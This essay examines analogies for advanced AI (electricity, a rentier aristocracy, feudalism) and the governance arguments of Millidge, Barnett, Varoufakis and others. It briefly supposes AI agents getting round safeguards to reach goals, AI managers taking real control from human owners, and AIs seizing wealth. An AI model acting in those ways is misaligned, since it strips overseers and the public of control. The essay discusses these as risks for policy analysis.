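# Analogies for advanced AI and their effect on governance: feudalism, ecology and other social and biological models

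## What an analogy does in an argument about AI

Analogies for advanced AI compare artificial intelligence, usually in a more capable form than exists today, to something people already understand, such as a feudal estate, a state that lives on oil, a species competing with its neighbours, or a child growing up. Economists, philosophers, biologists, lawyers and AI developers all draw them. Some use them only to make a strange subject easier to picture. Others use them to predict, for example, that people will live comfortably off the labour of machines or that machines will crowd people out, and recommend policies on that basis. The predictions contradict one another, so at least some of the analogies behind them must be flawed.

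### The basic terms

An analogy is a comparison used to infer something about one thing from its likeness to another. The familiar thing is the source, and the thing one wants to understand is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of the argument in three lines: the source resembles the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that it is "not unreasonable to think" the other planets have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. The conclusion of such an argument never follows with certainty, and no inhabitants have been found on the other planets.

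A mapping states which element of the source stands for which element of the target. For example, the Earth may stand for Mars, and our moon for the moons of Mars. A disanalogy is a difference between the source and the target that affects the conclusion. If the conclusion is that Mars has life, then its being far colder than the Earth is a disanalogy, but its being redder is not, because color has no bearing on whether anything lives there.

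A frame is looser than an analogy. It describes an issue in a way that makes some features, causes and remedies more prominent than others, and it need not contain an inference. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, notes that people have called data "oil", "sunlight", a "public utility" and "labour". Someone who accepts one of these words has accepted a good part of a policy before hearing any argument for it. If data is oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it. If it is sunlight, everyone should share it, and privacy gets less attention. If it is a public utility, it needs public investment and institutions to look after it. If it is labour, the people who generated it have a claim to it.

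Three terms about AI come up often. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. (The word is itself a metaphor, though Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, found no academic study of it as one.) An autonomous AI is a system that can earn, own, copy itself and pursue long-term aims without human direction; today's systems fit that description only partly, at best. Human disempowerment is humanity's loss of most of its influence over the economy, the state and culture. It could happen by force, or peacefully if people hand over one decision after another because machines decide faster or more cheaply, until people have little influence left. A badly aligned autonomous AI is the obvious route to disempowerment, but a well-aligned one could still disempower most people by serving an owner whose interests differ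 from theirs.

### Which likenesses count

The strength of an analogy depends on the relations two things share, not on how many likenesses one can list. The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the best-known account of this in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), where she compares a battery to a reservoir. The comparison works because both store potential energy and release it to power something else. The fact that both tend to be cylindrical adds nothing to it, and their differences in size and substance don't weaken it.

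Her theory has two main rules. The first is to drop the attributes of the objects and keep the relations between them. The second, which she calls systematicity, is to prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Her example is the old comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is yellow, but people don't infer that the nucleus is yellow, because color is an attribute. The sun is also hotter and more massive than the planets. These relations have the same form, but only the one about mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron. In both systems, two bodies attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Each body's acceleration is that force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body circles the heavier one. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet. Temperature does not appear in the equations for this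 motion, and changing it would change nothing else in the system, so people leave it out of the analogy.

This theory describes how people interpret analogies. Gentner wrote that whether the inferences are plausible "is a separate matter". In her more recent summary in *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) calls them candidate inferences and lists the tests they still have to pass. They must be structurally consistent and must not contradict what people already know about the target. If the person has a goal, the inferences should also be relevant to it.

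A closer structural match can even make an argument weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scientist who argued that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for the earlier, warmer Mars. The closeness of the match doesn't show whether each factor makes the conclusion more or less likely.

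People are also not very good at finding comparisons with the right structure. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked participants to build a persuasive analogy for a situation that shared its underlying plot with a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when it didn't. So if someone readily thinks of a robot servant or a scheming mind when they hear "AI", that is poor evidence that the comparison has the right structure. They may think of it only because of a surface similarity, such as the machine's ability to talk.

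### Explaining, suggesting, supporting

People use analogies to explain something, to suggest a hypothesis, or to support a conclusion. These make very different demands.

Explanation demands the least of an analogy. "Heat is like water", another of Gentner's examples, helps a learner see why a warm house cools in winter, because heat escapes from it much as water runs out of a punctured vessel. Physicists once took the likeness much further, using it to guide the theory of heat conduction until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid in a pipe, is not conserved. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book on models in science did much to start the modern discussion, held that the analogy then became unacceptable. Perhaps it did for scientific reasoning, but a teacher can still use it, because the teacher already knows from other sources how heat behaves and only needs the class to understand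 the basic idea.

An analogy used to suggest a hypothesis also does not need to rest on shared causes. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Researchers had previously seen this only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also dull pain as morphine does, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed this. Schaumann did not need to know that the two drugs worked by the same mechanism, because he used the analogy only to choose what to test. The evidence for his conclusion came from the trials, and he would have lost some time if his guess had been wrong.

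Using an analogy to support a conclusion is harder. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, mountain tops catch the morning sun before the valleys do. He could not go and check, but he concluded from this likeness that the moon has mountains, and he gave a reasonable estimate of their height. His argument works because sunlight and high ground produce this effect by the same process on the moon as on Earth. Without that shared process, the resemblance would have given him no reason to believe in lunar mountains.

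Hesse made this a requirement. The known likenesses must be causally connected, in the source, with the feature one wants to infer, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. This is too strict as a rule for all analogies. Mathematicians argue by analogy from rectangles to boxes, where no causes are involved. Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning is another exception. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from the colour of the light to the sulphurous smell, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to the thirteenth. The encyclopedia's entry still counts this as a plausible argument, which seems fair. But Franklin's next sentence was "Let the experiment be made,"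 and like Schaumann he had both a good hypothesis and a way to check it.

Forecasts about advanced AI can rarely be checked in time. Nobody can hand one economy to autonomous AI, keep another as a control, and compare how people fare in each. The causes therefore have to provide the support that an experiment otherwise would, so an analogy that supports a forecast needs them in a way that an explanation or a hypothesis does not.

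The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed a more flexible version of Hesse's test, with two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred one in the source, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The second condition fails if there is a critical disanalogy, meaning that the target is known to lack something the connection depends on. Bartha leaves the kind of connection open, so for rectangles it can be a mathematical proof. When the source is a society or an ecosystem and the conclusion is a prediction, the connection is nearly always causal. For example, peasants paid rent because the lord controlled the land. Anyone who expects the public to pay rent to AI companies in the same way has to identify what corresponds to the land and show that the public cannot do without it.

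Even an argument that meets both of Bartha's conditions shows only that an idea is plausible enough to deserve investigation, not that it is probable. People often claim more. No known formula converts a degree of similarity into a probability. The philosopher John Norton denies that any universal scheme for analogical reasoning exists, and Bartha (2020) agrees, so each analogy has to be judged on the facts of its case.

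### "AI is the new electricity"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the comparison between AI and electricity famous. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported a talk in which Ng, then chief scientist at the research arm of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that electricity had "transformed almost everything" a century earlier. According to the abstract of a later talk, MIT CSAIL's *Andrew Ng*, AI "is beginning to transform every major industry".

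The parts of an electricity system are easy to match with those of AI. The power station corresponds to the data centre that runs a model, the grid to the internet, the current to the model's output, the motors and lamps to the applications that software firms build on the model, and the electricity company to the AI company.

One inference that carries over from electricity is that AI will spread through nearly every industry. Electricity spread because a single supply could drive a lathe, a tram or a refrigerator. Developers can likewise adapt one general AI model to translation, programming, drug research or customer service. Maas's entry for AI as a "generally enabling technology" lists increasing returns to scale and changes in the relative value of capital and labour, with effects on inequality, as further consequences. The analogy makes wide use reasonable to expect, but it doesn't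 show when that will happen and gives little indication of who will gain.

People control electricity, which is dangerous, with fuses, insulation, wiring codes and trained electricians. The inference that similar engineering standards will keep AI under control fails for autonomous AI. Fuses and codes work because current has no aims and follows physical paths that engineers can calculate in advance. An AI agent, meaning a system that works towards a goal through steps of its own choosing, may look for a way round a safeguard that stands between it and the goal. AI agents therefore lack the feature on which electricity's safety depends, which is what Bartha means by a critical disanalogy. The inference would hold up much better for a program that only sorts photographs.

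Ng said in 2017 that fears of AI replacing humans were misplaced because AI was "still extremely limited" next to human intelligence. He based this reassurance on the systems of the time, not on the analogy with electricity, so it has to be checked again as the systems change. An analogy for AI can also be sound when someone first draws it and unsound ten years later, even if the thing AI is compared to still behaves the same way, as electricity has since 1900.

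### How analogies reach policy

Maas argues that metaphors affect technology policy at five stages. He uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably. At the invention stage, metaphors influence what people try to build. By one account, engineers kept investing in the electric car in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its EV1, partly because they saw it as a "computer on wheels". Soviet philosophers, by contrast, rejected the comparison between man and machine. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with", and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

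Metaphors also influence who studies a technology's effects. The likeness between program code and legal text, for instance, brought legal scholars to software. Then they help to set the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by dwelling on the injuries, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots". Once policymaking is under way, a word can favour one set of tools over another. Regulators who call AI a "product" reach for product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development, as well as harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer injuries. (Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" shifted the remedies people favoured, and he notes that proposals modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency bring assumptions from the nuclear case with them.)

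The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics of the suit instead compared the programs to an "art inspector" who measures pictures but keeps none. Training looks like copying under the first description, but may be lawful under the second.

In most of these cases, a metaphor accompanied an outcome, but it is hard to tell how much the metaphor contributed. An anti-American campaign targeted Soviet cybernetics, so the rejection of the analogy may have been as much an effect of the politics as a cause of anything. The legal examples are stronger evidence of influence, because lawyers argue openly from similarity and a judge who accepts the similarity has a reason to apply the rule.

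Maas's review also collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups, by the aspect of AI that each one describes.

| Group | Aspect of AI | Examples | What one example stresses to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, brain, organism, alien | Black box: opacity, weak accountability, loss of human understanding |
| Operation | How it works | Agent, evolutionary process, pattern-matcher | Agent: response to goals and incentives, power moving away from humans |
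| Relation | How people stand towards it | Tool, animal, slave, "mind children" | "Mind children": parental duties, humanity as a good or bad example |
| Function | How people use it | Judge, weapon, labour substitute, the new electricity | Labour substitute: retraining, compensation, economic disruption |
| Impact | Its unintended effects | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions, driver of existential risk | Usurper: gradual surrender of human choice and control over the future |

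Several of these are frames more than analogies. "Labour substitute", for example, describes what AI might do to jobs without comparing it to anything. The metaphors in use also change quickly. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a rough comparison of the metaphors current in 2024 and 2025, found that funhouse mirrors and "theft-tech" were replacing crystal balls and oracles.

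### Can an analogy be wrong?

Maas writes that an analogy "cannot be 'wrong,'" only more tenuous, and more or less suitable for a given purpose or set of values. This is sensible for many legal questions. For example, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may have some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but may be liable for what it produces if it is more like an author. Because a chatbot is somewhat like both, a court has to ask what the statute is for.

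An analogy used as a forecast can be wrong even if it suits its user's purpose. Suppose a ministry adopts the electricity comparison because it suits a programme of industrial investment, and then concludes that people will keep control of AI as they kept control of the grid. The ministry's purposes have no bearing on whether people will keep control. In Maas's defence, the comparison itself is never false, only the inference someone draws from it. But someone who offers an analogy as a forecast is offering that inference. Maas partly concedes the point when he writes that careless analogies mislead by missing a key trait of the technology or by alleging characteristics it does not have, since both are mistakes of fact.

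The disputed facts about advanced AI mostly concern who holds control, what the parties compete for, and who benefits. A writer who compares AI to electricity, an aristocracy or competing species has usually answered all three questions before giving a reason for any of the answers. With electricity, utilities and their customers hold control. Companies compete for fuel and buyers, but the current itself competes with nobody. Users and owners share the gains in proportions that depend on prices and law. In an aristocracy, the landowners hold control and live on what their tenants produce. Among competing species, nobody holds control, the contest is over food and territory, and the survivors take what there is.

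A single analogy also tends to hide that whether humans control AI and whether its benefits are widely shared can have different answers. A few owners could keep AI under perfect control and share none of the proceeds, while a whole population could live very well off machines it can no longer direct.

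## Humanity as an aristocracy living off AI labour

Some people who expect AI to take over most work think humans will stay in charge because they will still own the capital, meaning the land, buildings, machines, patents and company shares that production depends on. AI systems would do the work, and humanity would become a class of rentiers, people who live on income from what they own.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that history gives little support to this hope. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy owned most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics. Millidge compares humans to the aristocrats, today's assets to their land, and AIs to the tenants who worked the land and later to the industrialists who no longer depended on it. If owning capital were enough to stay on top, the aristocrats should have prospered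 from industrialisation, because they had the money that canals, railways and factories required. Instead, they had little or no influence within 100 to 200 years, and in many countries they lost it peacefully. Millidge thinks humans could lose their dominance in the same way, even if they start out owning everything and nobody resorts to force.

He expects people to live far better than they do now, much as someone with a modest fortune and a country house today has medicine and travel that a powerful lord lacked a few centuries ago. But humanity's share of wealth would shrink, and with it people's say over what happens next. He expects this to take many decades or even centuries, partly because power plants and factories take time to build.

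### Five reasons why owners lose ground

Millidge gives five reasons why the owners of old capital fall behind in an economic revolution. One is that capital changes its form. Before industrialisation it was mostly farmland, which gave a modest and fairly predictable yield. Factories were riskier, but they returned far more and could expand in a way farmland could not, so industrialists who began with little overtook wealthy landowners. In an AI economy the new capital might be computing power or the AI systems themselves. Someone who owns a house and some supermarket shares owns neither, and would have to recognise the new capital and buy it in time.

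Millidge next argues that an owner can't reliably avoid this problem by buying a small piece of everything, as an index fund does, because nobody can really buy everything. Funds that track the S&P 500 hold large, established American companies, while much of the growth in a revolution comes from firms that are new or don't exist yet. Even venture capital funds cannot invest in every start-up in Silicon Valley. The best new firms may not want much outside money either. Many industrialists borrowed enough for one mill or mine and paid for the next one out of the profits. This is hard to reconcile with Millidge's own remark that both revolutions required huge investments. A company that needs an expensive data centre has to raise money from investors, who will want a share of the proceeds. So this reason applies best to AI businesses that need little computing power, and rather poorly to the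 companies that build the largest models.

Owners of capital also lose some of its value to the people who use it. Suppose a field earns a farmer £20 a year beyond what he needs to live on. The landlord knows this from decades of letting such fields, so he charges close to £20. Then a manufacturer wants the field for a mill that will earn £100. The landlord knows farming but not spinning, so he charges only £30. The manufacturer keeps £70 and can soon buy land of his own. To prevent this, the landlord would need perfect price discrimination, which means charging each customer the most that customer would pay. Human owners would have to charge every AI agent that rented a machine or borrowed money from them this way, in new industries that the agents understood better than the owners did. Millidge thinks the owners would fail even if they all joined a single cartel, because they still wouldn't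 know what to charge.

This reason depends on entrepreneurs being scarce, and AI entrepreneurs may not be. The manufacturer kept his £70 partly because few people could run a mill and many landowners had fields to let, as Millidge points out. AI systems are software, so whoever holds a capable one can run more copies of it. If a thousand equally good copies bid for the same field, the rent will rise until nearly all of the £100 goes to the landlord, even if the landlord knows nothing about spinning. Because the industrialists' bargaining power came from their scarcity, a lack of scarcity among AI entrepreneurs would be a critical disanalogy in Bartha's sense. AI entrepreneurs could still be scarce if, for example, the law limited copying or one of them knew something that the others didn't.

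Once newcomers have some capital, they earn returns on it, and Millidge argues that the original owners' share must shrink with every round of growth unless they capture all of the new value. The strength of the argument depends largely on this claim, which can be checked with arithmetic.

The last reason is that owners can lose control to managers. Shareholders often have small stakes in hundreds of companies and little reason to watch any one of them closely, while a company's managers know it well and focus on it. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AIs that work faster than people and coordinate more easily with each other. Humans could then remain the owners on paper but have no real influence over decisions. A ban on AI property would not prevent this, because it could happen even if AIs owned nothing. One reader replied to Millidge that owners with well-aligned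 AIs would not have this problem. The reader compared their position to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who held half the capital also had half of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The reply seems right if alignment works that well, but the history of landowners is not evidence about whether it will.

### How fast would the owners' share shrink?

Millidge says that even if only 1% of value leaks to newcomers in each round, the owners' share will decline geometrically. He is right that it would approach zero, but how long this takes depends on what leaks, which he does not specify. The arithmetic that follows is not his.

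Suppose each round removes 1% of the owners' whole share, as could happen if every round replaced the entire stock of capital. They would hold 99% after one round, 98.01% after two, and 0.99ⁿ after n rounds. Their share would halve in 69 rounds.

Now suppose the owners keep everything they already have, but a fraction L of the new wealth from their capital goes to newcomers, who keep all the returns on their own capital. The economy doubles each round. Owners who begin a round with 100 produce another 100, keep 100 × (1 − L) of it, and end with 100 × (2 − L). Because the economy has doubled, their share of it is multiplied by 1 − L/2.

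| Share of new wealth that leaks | Doublings until owners hold less than half | Growth of the economy by then | Time at 3% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | n/a | n/a |
| 1% | 139 | 7 × 10⁴¹ times | About 3,300 years |
| 10% | 14 | About 16,000 times | About 330 years |
| 25% | 6 | 64 times | About 140 years |
| 50% | 3 | 8 times | About 70 years |

The leakage rate determines whether the owners keep their majority. At 1% the leak hardly matters, because they would lose their majority only if the economy became 7 × 10⁴¹ times larger, which will not happen. At 50% they lose it after the economy doubles three times, which would take 70 years at 3% growth and about eight years at 30%.

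Millidge estimates that incumbents today, like those in the Industrial Revolution, capture less than half of the value. He gives no source for this, and it would not be the right figure even if it were accurate. When a young founder overtakes an old family firm, wealth moves from some humans to others, and humanity still owns all of it. Only wealth that goes to AIs reduces humanity's share. If AIs cannot own anything, the leakage rate is zero. (An AI might get round such a rule by controlling a company that a human owns on paper, so the true rate under a ban could be somewhat above zero.)

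The calculation also assumes that no wealth flows back from AIs to humans. If 10% of the new wealth from human capital leaked to AIs, but AIs paid 5% of their new wealth to humans in tax, the human share would settle at one third instead of falling towards zero.

Differences in saving could matter even more than the leakage of wealth to AIs. Suppose AIs hold only 1% of all wealth, no more leaks to them, and everyone's capital earns 10% a year. If humans spend half of their income while AIs reinvest all of theirs, the AIs will own as much as the humans after about 99 years. A law that only stopped further transfers to AIs would not prevent this once they owned some property.

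### What happened to the aristocrats

An early objection to Millidge was that his example supports the opposite conclusion, because the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Whether it does depends on the country and on whether one measures the nobles' wealth or their share of total wealth.

In 1874, 363 people, most of them with titles, held 24% of the arable land in England, according to figures cited in *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017). In the usual account, which Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) set out to explain in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, a new class of entrepreneurs, mostly from the urban middle classes, became Britain's economic elite over the nineteenth century, and the landed families eventually lost their predominance in both wealth and politics.

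Probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die, complicate this account. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but the peers' estates grew after inflation, and over the whole period there was no link between their wealth and the price of land. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already put money into other assets, which is likely but not certain, since the records give only the total value of each estate. On their analysis, the decline in peers' wealth came after the First World War, starting with those who inherited their titles around 1922.

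Even then the peers did not fall behind other rich people, whose fortunes also shrank. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth in 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Taxes probably caused much of this decline. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20% to 40% in 1920 and had reached 80% by 1950, although some of the apparent loss may be money that families gave away early or put into trusts to avoid the tax. An article in The Conversation puts the peers' mean wealth at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, and at about £5 million after the decline. The median peer was still a millionaire in every decade.

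*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which also uses probate records, finds that the serious decline began later, with the Second World War. Businessmen who had recently received peerages were much richer than the old landed peers and kept average wealth up between the wars. It also finds that peers' estates recovered from the 1980s, returning to Victorian levels after adjustment for inflation, but not relative to the country's wealth.

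These studies weaken Millidge's first two reasons. British peers seem to have moved their money into new forms of capital without index funds, and they kept pace with the rest of the rich for a century. But the records start in 1858, several decades into the Industrial Revolution, so they cannot show how much landowners' wealth had already declined relative to industrialists'. Both studies also leave out land that families had tied up in legal settlements. Peers could also remain among the richest people in the country while owning much less of it, which is the outcome Millidge predicts for humans.

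Bengtsson and colleagues studied the wealth of Swedish nobles using inventories that list every piece of property, with more than 200 noble estates for each of the years 1750, 1800, 1850 and 1900. Nobles were less than 0.5% of the population in 1750 and held 29% of private wealth. By 1900 they held 5%, which means their share halved about every 60 years. The average noble went from being 60 times as rich as the average Swede to 19 times as rich. These figures imply that nobles also shrank by nearly half as a proportion of the population, which explains a good part of their lost share. Humans could shrink as a proportion of the population much faster if AIs are counted in it, since copying an AI takes far less time than raising a child.

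The losses were very uneven. By 1900, 40% of the nobles in the sample were poorer than the average Swede, compared with about a tenth in 1750. The counts and barons at the top did much better by holding on to land, which rose from 37% to 69% of their wealth over the period. Nobles without such titles moved into loans, shares and other investments, and fell further behind. The richest noble in the 1900 sample, Baron Otto Ramel, had 87% of his wealth in agriculture, and a Ramel had also been among the three richest in 1750. This success of old landed wealth is the opposite of what Millidge's first reason would suggest. The likely explanation is that the population was growing and farmland became much more valuable. Old capital can gain from a revolution if the new economy needs more of it, and in an AI economy this might be true of land, minerals or sources of energy.

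In France, some rentiers did very well out of industrialisation. Using estate tax returns, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal found in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy* that wealth became more concentrated until 1914 as industrial and financial estates grew. The gains went more to retired people living off their capital than to entrepreneurs. Piketty and colleagues also find that aristocratic fortunes declined in the later part of this period, and figures cited by Bengtsson and colleagues show the nobles' share of private wealth in Paris falling from 30% in 1847 to 15% in 1911. Living off capital remained lucrative until a series of shocks after 1914 brought the great fortunes down.

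Many landed families failed to take the lead in industry, even though they had the most money to invest. Doepke and Zilibotti think this was partly because of how parents raised their children. Craftsmen and merchants had to work hard for years before they earned much from their skills, so they taught their children patience and a work ethic. Landowners could count on steady rents, so they taught theirs to enjoy leisure, from classical music to fox hunting. These differences mattered little until industry began to reward people who saved and waited. Credit markets were thin, so patient people could not offset these differences by lending to impatient ones. The heirs of successful industrialists then took up the habits of the aristocracy, and their businesses grew more slowly.

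If this is right, humans who lived entirely off AI labour might lose ground by spending their income and losing interest in business, much as in the calculation about saving. The theory fits the history, but it is not a direct measurement of what landowners' children wanted. The studies of British peers also suggest that many aristocrats invested quite sensibly despite their refined taste for leisure.

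The British case also reverses the order of events that Millidge expects for humans. He thinks people's political power will outlast their economic power, and the welfare state will pass some of the AIs' wealth on to them. British peers lost political power first. They were the ruling class through the House of Lords until the start of the twentieth century, and their wealth declined only after that, under governments that taxed inheritance heavily. For humans too, how much wealth the owners keep may depend largely on who makes the laws on property and tax.

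### Opposite policies from one analogy

Millidge proposes preventing populations of autonomous AIs from emerging and letting only humans pursue long-term aims. He would allow AI agents to do short tasks, such as running a business process or organising an event, as long as they strictly follow human instructions. Regulators could require a human to approve or audit what AI systems do. He believes developers have little economic reason to build AIs that pursue long-term aims. One reader disagreed, pointing out that an employee who can work towards a distant goal is usually worth more than one who can't. The reader's view seems more plausible. Millidge does not expect the restrictions to hold for ever, but he hopes they will last until people can merge with AI systems and compete with them on equal terms.

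Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, accepts most of Millidge's analysis but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He would gradually grant sufficiently capable AIs legal freedoms, including the freedom to work for themselves and own what they earn. He says the aristocracy lost its dominance, but many aristocrats prospered. Some invested in industry or became industrialists. Others did neither and still lived better than their grandparents, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. If they had acted together to protect their class, they might have delayed industrialisation by a few decades, but many of them would have been worse off.

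Barnett's case rests on a distinction between peaceful and violent human disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humans keep their rights and live alongside AIs in a way that benefits both. It would not be peaceful if AIs stole people's wealth and left them destitute, or heated the atmosphere until humans could no longer survive. Barnett thinks many discussions of AI risk treat any loss of human dominance as a disaster when only the violent kind clearly is one.

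He gives a moral reason and a practical one for allowing the peaceful kind. He thinks it is wrong to deny a sophisticated mind freedom merely because it runs on chips, when we grant human children freedom as they grow up. In practice, he expects AIs to have less reason to fight if they can pursue their aims lawfully. If humans treat them purely as tools, they may conclude that violence is the only way to get what they want. He accepts that AIs are harder to predict than humans, and would restrict those that proved dangerous, as the law restricts violent criminals.

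Millidge and Barnett agree on much of what happened to the aristocrats, and both think humans could become richer while their share of wealth declines. They differ mainly on whether that outcome is acceptable. Millidge wants humans to keep control of the future, while Barnett cares more about how well individuals live, whether human or AI. The analogy cannot settle which of these matters more.

The history of aristocracies gives mixed support to Barnett's claim that individuals would be safe. The British peers stayed rich, but two in five Swedish nobles ended up poorer than the average Swede. Most people today also own far less than a typical noble did, so they would start as the poorer members of this aristocracy. The families who replaced the aristocrats were human and wanted much the same property laws, and Doepke and Zilibotti note that marriages between the two groups became common.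 An aristocrat who lost his political power could therefore reasonably expect to keep his house. Barnett needs some reason to expect the same of AIs, and his main one is that peaceful trade will suit them better than conflict. That may be true while humans still have something to trade, or enough power to make conflict harmful to AIs.

### Where would the AIs get their money?

A reader of Barnett's argument raised a more basic difficulty, that AIs might have no way to build up wealth. The newcomers who overtook the aristocrats did so by earning money from their labour. AIs would start with nothing, and few people are likely to give them a fortune. A government could pay them a basic income, but only if it also limited how many AIs anyone could create, since otherwise somebody could bankrupt it by making more of them. AIs would then have to rely on wages, but if developers can run as many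 copies of an AI as they like, competition will push its wage down to the cost of its computers and electricity, leaving it nothing to save. Human wages might eventually collapse too, but humans would begin with all the wealth.

Barnett replied that people freed from slavery usually received no significant property either, and still gained some independence through paid work. He also thought that AIs might earn more than subsistence at first, because capital is abundant today relative to labour, which is why human wages are well above subsistence. He suggested that if OpenAI's GPT-4o could own itself and sell its work, it might earn $20 a month, enough to pay for its own hosting and perhaps for other aims, though he did not think it was capable enough to deserve this freedom. Wages would fall once AIs saturated the labour market, and how quickly that happened would depend on whether creating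 an AI became much cheaper than creating ordinary capital. Regulation could also keep AI wages high indefinitely by making new AIs expensive.

Barnett's reply shows that AIs could have some income for a while, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Unlike a freed slave, an AI can be copied quickly and in large numbers. If GPT-4o earned more than its hosting cost, someone could start another copy and charge less, so the $20 would not last long without a limit on copying. That makes his suggestion about regulation the strongest part of the reply, but it also means AIs would accumulate wealth largely because governments had decided to let them.

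The same objection weakens Millidge's argument. If AIs earn only enough to keep running, they cannot build up capital through work, and dilution has to begin with profits, gifts or theft. Human owners would then lose less from AIs' legal freedom than Millidge fears, but AIs would also gain less than Barnett hopes, and so have less reason to keep the peace.

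## AI owners as feudal lords and the public as serfs

If AI systems never earn anything for themselves, whatever they produce belongs to their owners, and most people own very little. Several writers therefore expect something like feudalism, in which the companies and investors who own AI are the lords, everyone else is a serf, and AI takes the place of land. In this analogy the hierarchy is among humans, some of whom keep control of the machines, whereas the comparison with an aristocracy put all of humanity on the same side.

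### What feudalism was

In its narrow sense, feudalism was an arrangement between powerful men. A lord granted a vassal land, called a fief, and protection, and the vassal promised him loyalty and military service. Serfs were not part of this arrangement. They were peasants who worked on a lord's estate, owed him labour or part of their crop, and could not lawfully leave. Today "feudalism" usually covers both relationships, although some medievalists avoid the word because practice varied so much by place and century.

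Historians disagree about what defined feudalism. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, explains that for Marxists it was a way of taking a surplus from peasants. The peasants had their own tools and animals and could use common land, so they could feed themselves without the lord. He took part of what they grew by appealing to custom or law, and used violence if they refused. Workers under capitalism have no land or tools of their own and need a job to live, so an employer can profit from them without threatening them. Most other historians define feudalism by who ruled. Landholders exercised powers that a modern state keeps for itself, and peasants had nowhere to appeal against them.

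| Feature of feudalism | Nearest equivalent with AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Lords control land that others need | Data centres, AI models, or capital in general | Only if people can't do without them or find them elsewhere |
| Peasants produce the surplus | Users supply data, reviews and videos | Partly today, but not once machines do all the work |
| Law and force keep peasants on the estate | Switching to another service is costly | Weakly |
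| Lord and vassal have duties to each other | Companies write terms of service | Hardly at all |
| Lords judge and punish | Companies suspend accounts | Partly, though they can't imprison anyone |
| Rank passes from parent to child | Heirs inherit shares | Yes, if work and new businesses no longer make people rich |

For forecasting, the most important difference is that feudal lords needed their peasants. Without them a lord had no one to work his fields, so he had a reason to keep them alive and on his estate. Someone who owned machines that could do everything would not have that reason, so the public would be in a weaker position than serfs were.

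### Is this still capitalism?

In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis claims that a new system has already replaced capitalism, with digital platforms in place of markets and rent in place of profit. He describes the platforms' owners as lords, the businesses that sell on the platforms as vassals, and the users as serfs.

*The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (Varoufakis, 2026) bases its argument on cloud capital, meaning networked machines that produce influence over people's behaviour. It does not claim that history has gone backwards. In one of its examples, people ask Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for small favours, and Amazon's software uses their requests to give them better advice. Once they trust the advice, they will buy a book or an electric bicycle on Alexa's recommendation. Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price, although it did nothing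 to make the product. Varoufakis calls this cloud rent. Users also do unpaid work for the platforms, because every review, video and purchase improves the service and makes it harder for them to leave.

Some people who compare technology companies to feudal lords treat personal data as the new land. Varoufakis disagrees, because if data were the new land, a law giving people full property rights over their data would abolish the new system overnight. He doesn't think a system that could be abolished so easily could have replaced capitalism.

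Morozov thinks that what others call feudalism is ordinary capitalism. In a passage that Varoufakis quotes, he argues that Google invests huge sums to produce search results and can pass for "a regular capitalist firm". He also thinks the feudal label assumes that capitalists have only ever made money by hiring workers and competing with each other. But capitalism in rich countries also grew on cheap resources taken from poorer ones, so a company taking things by force or stealth is no sign that capitalism has ended.

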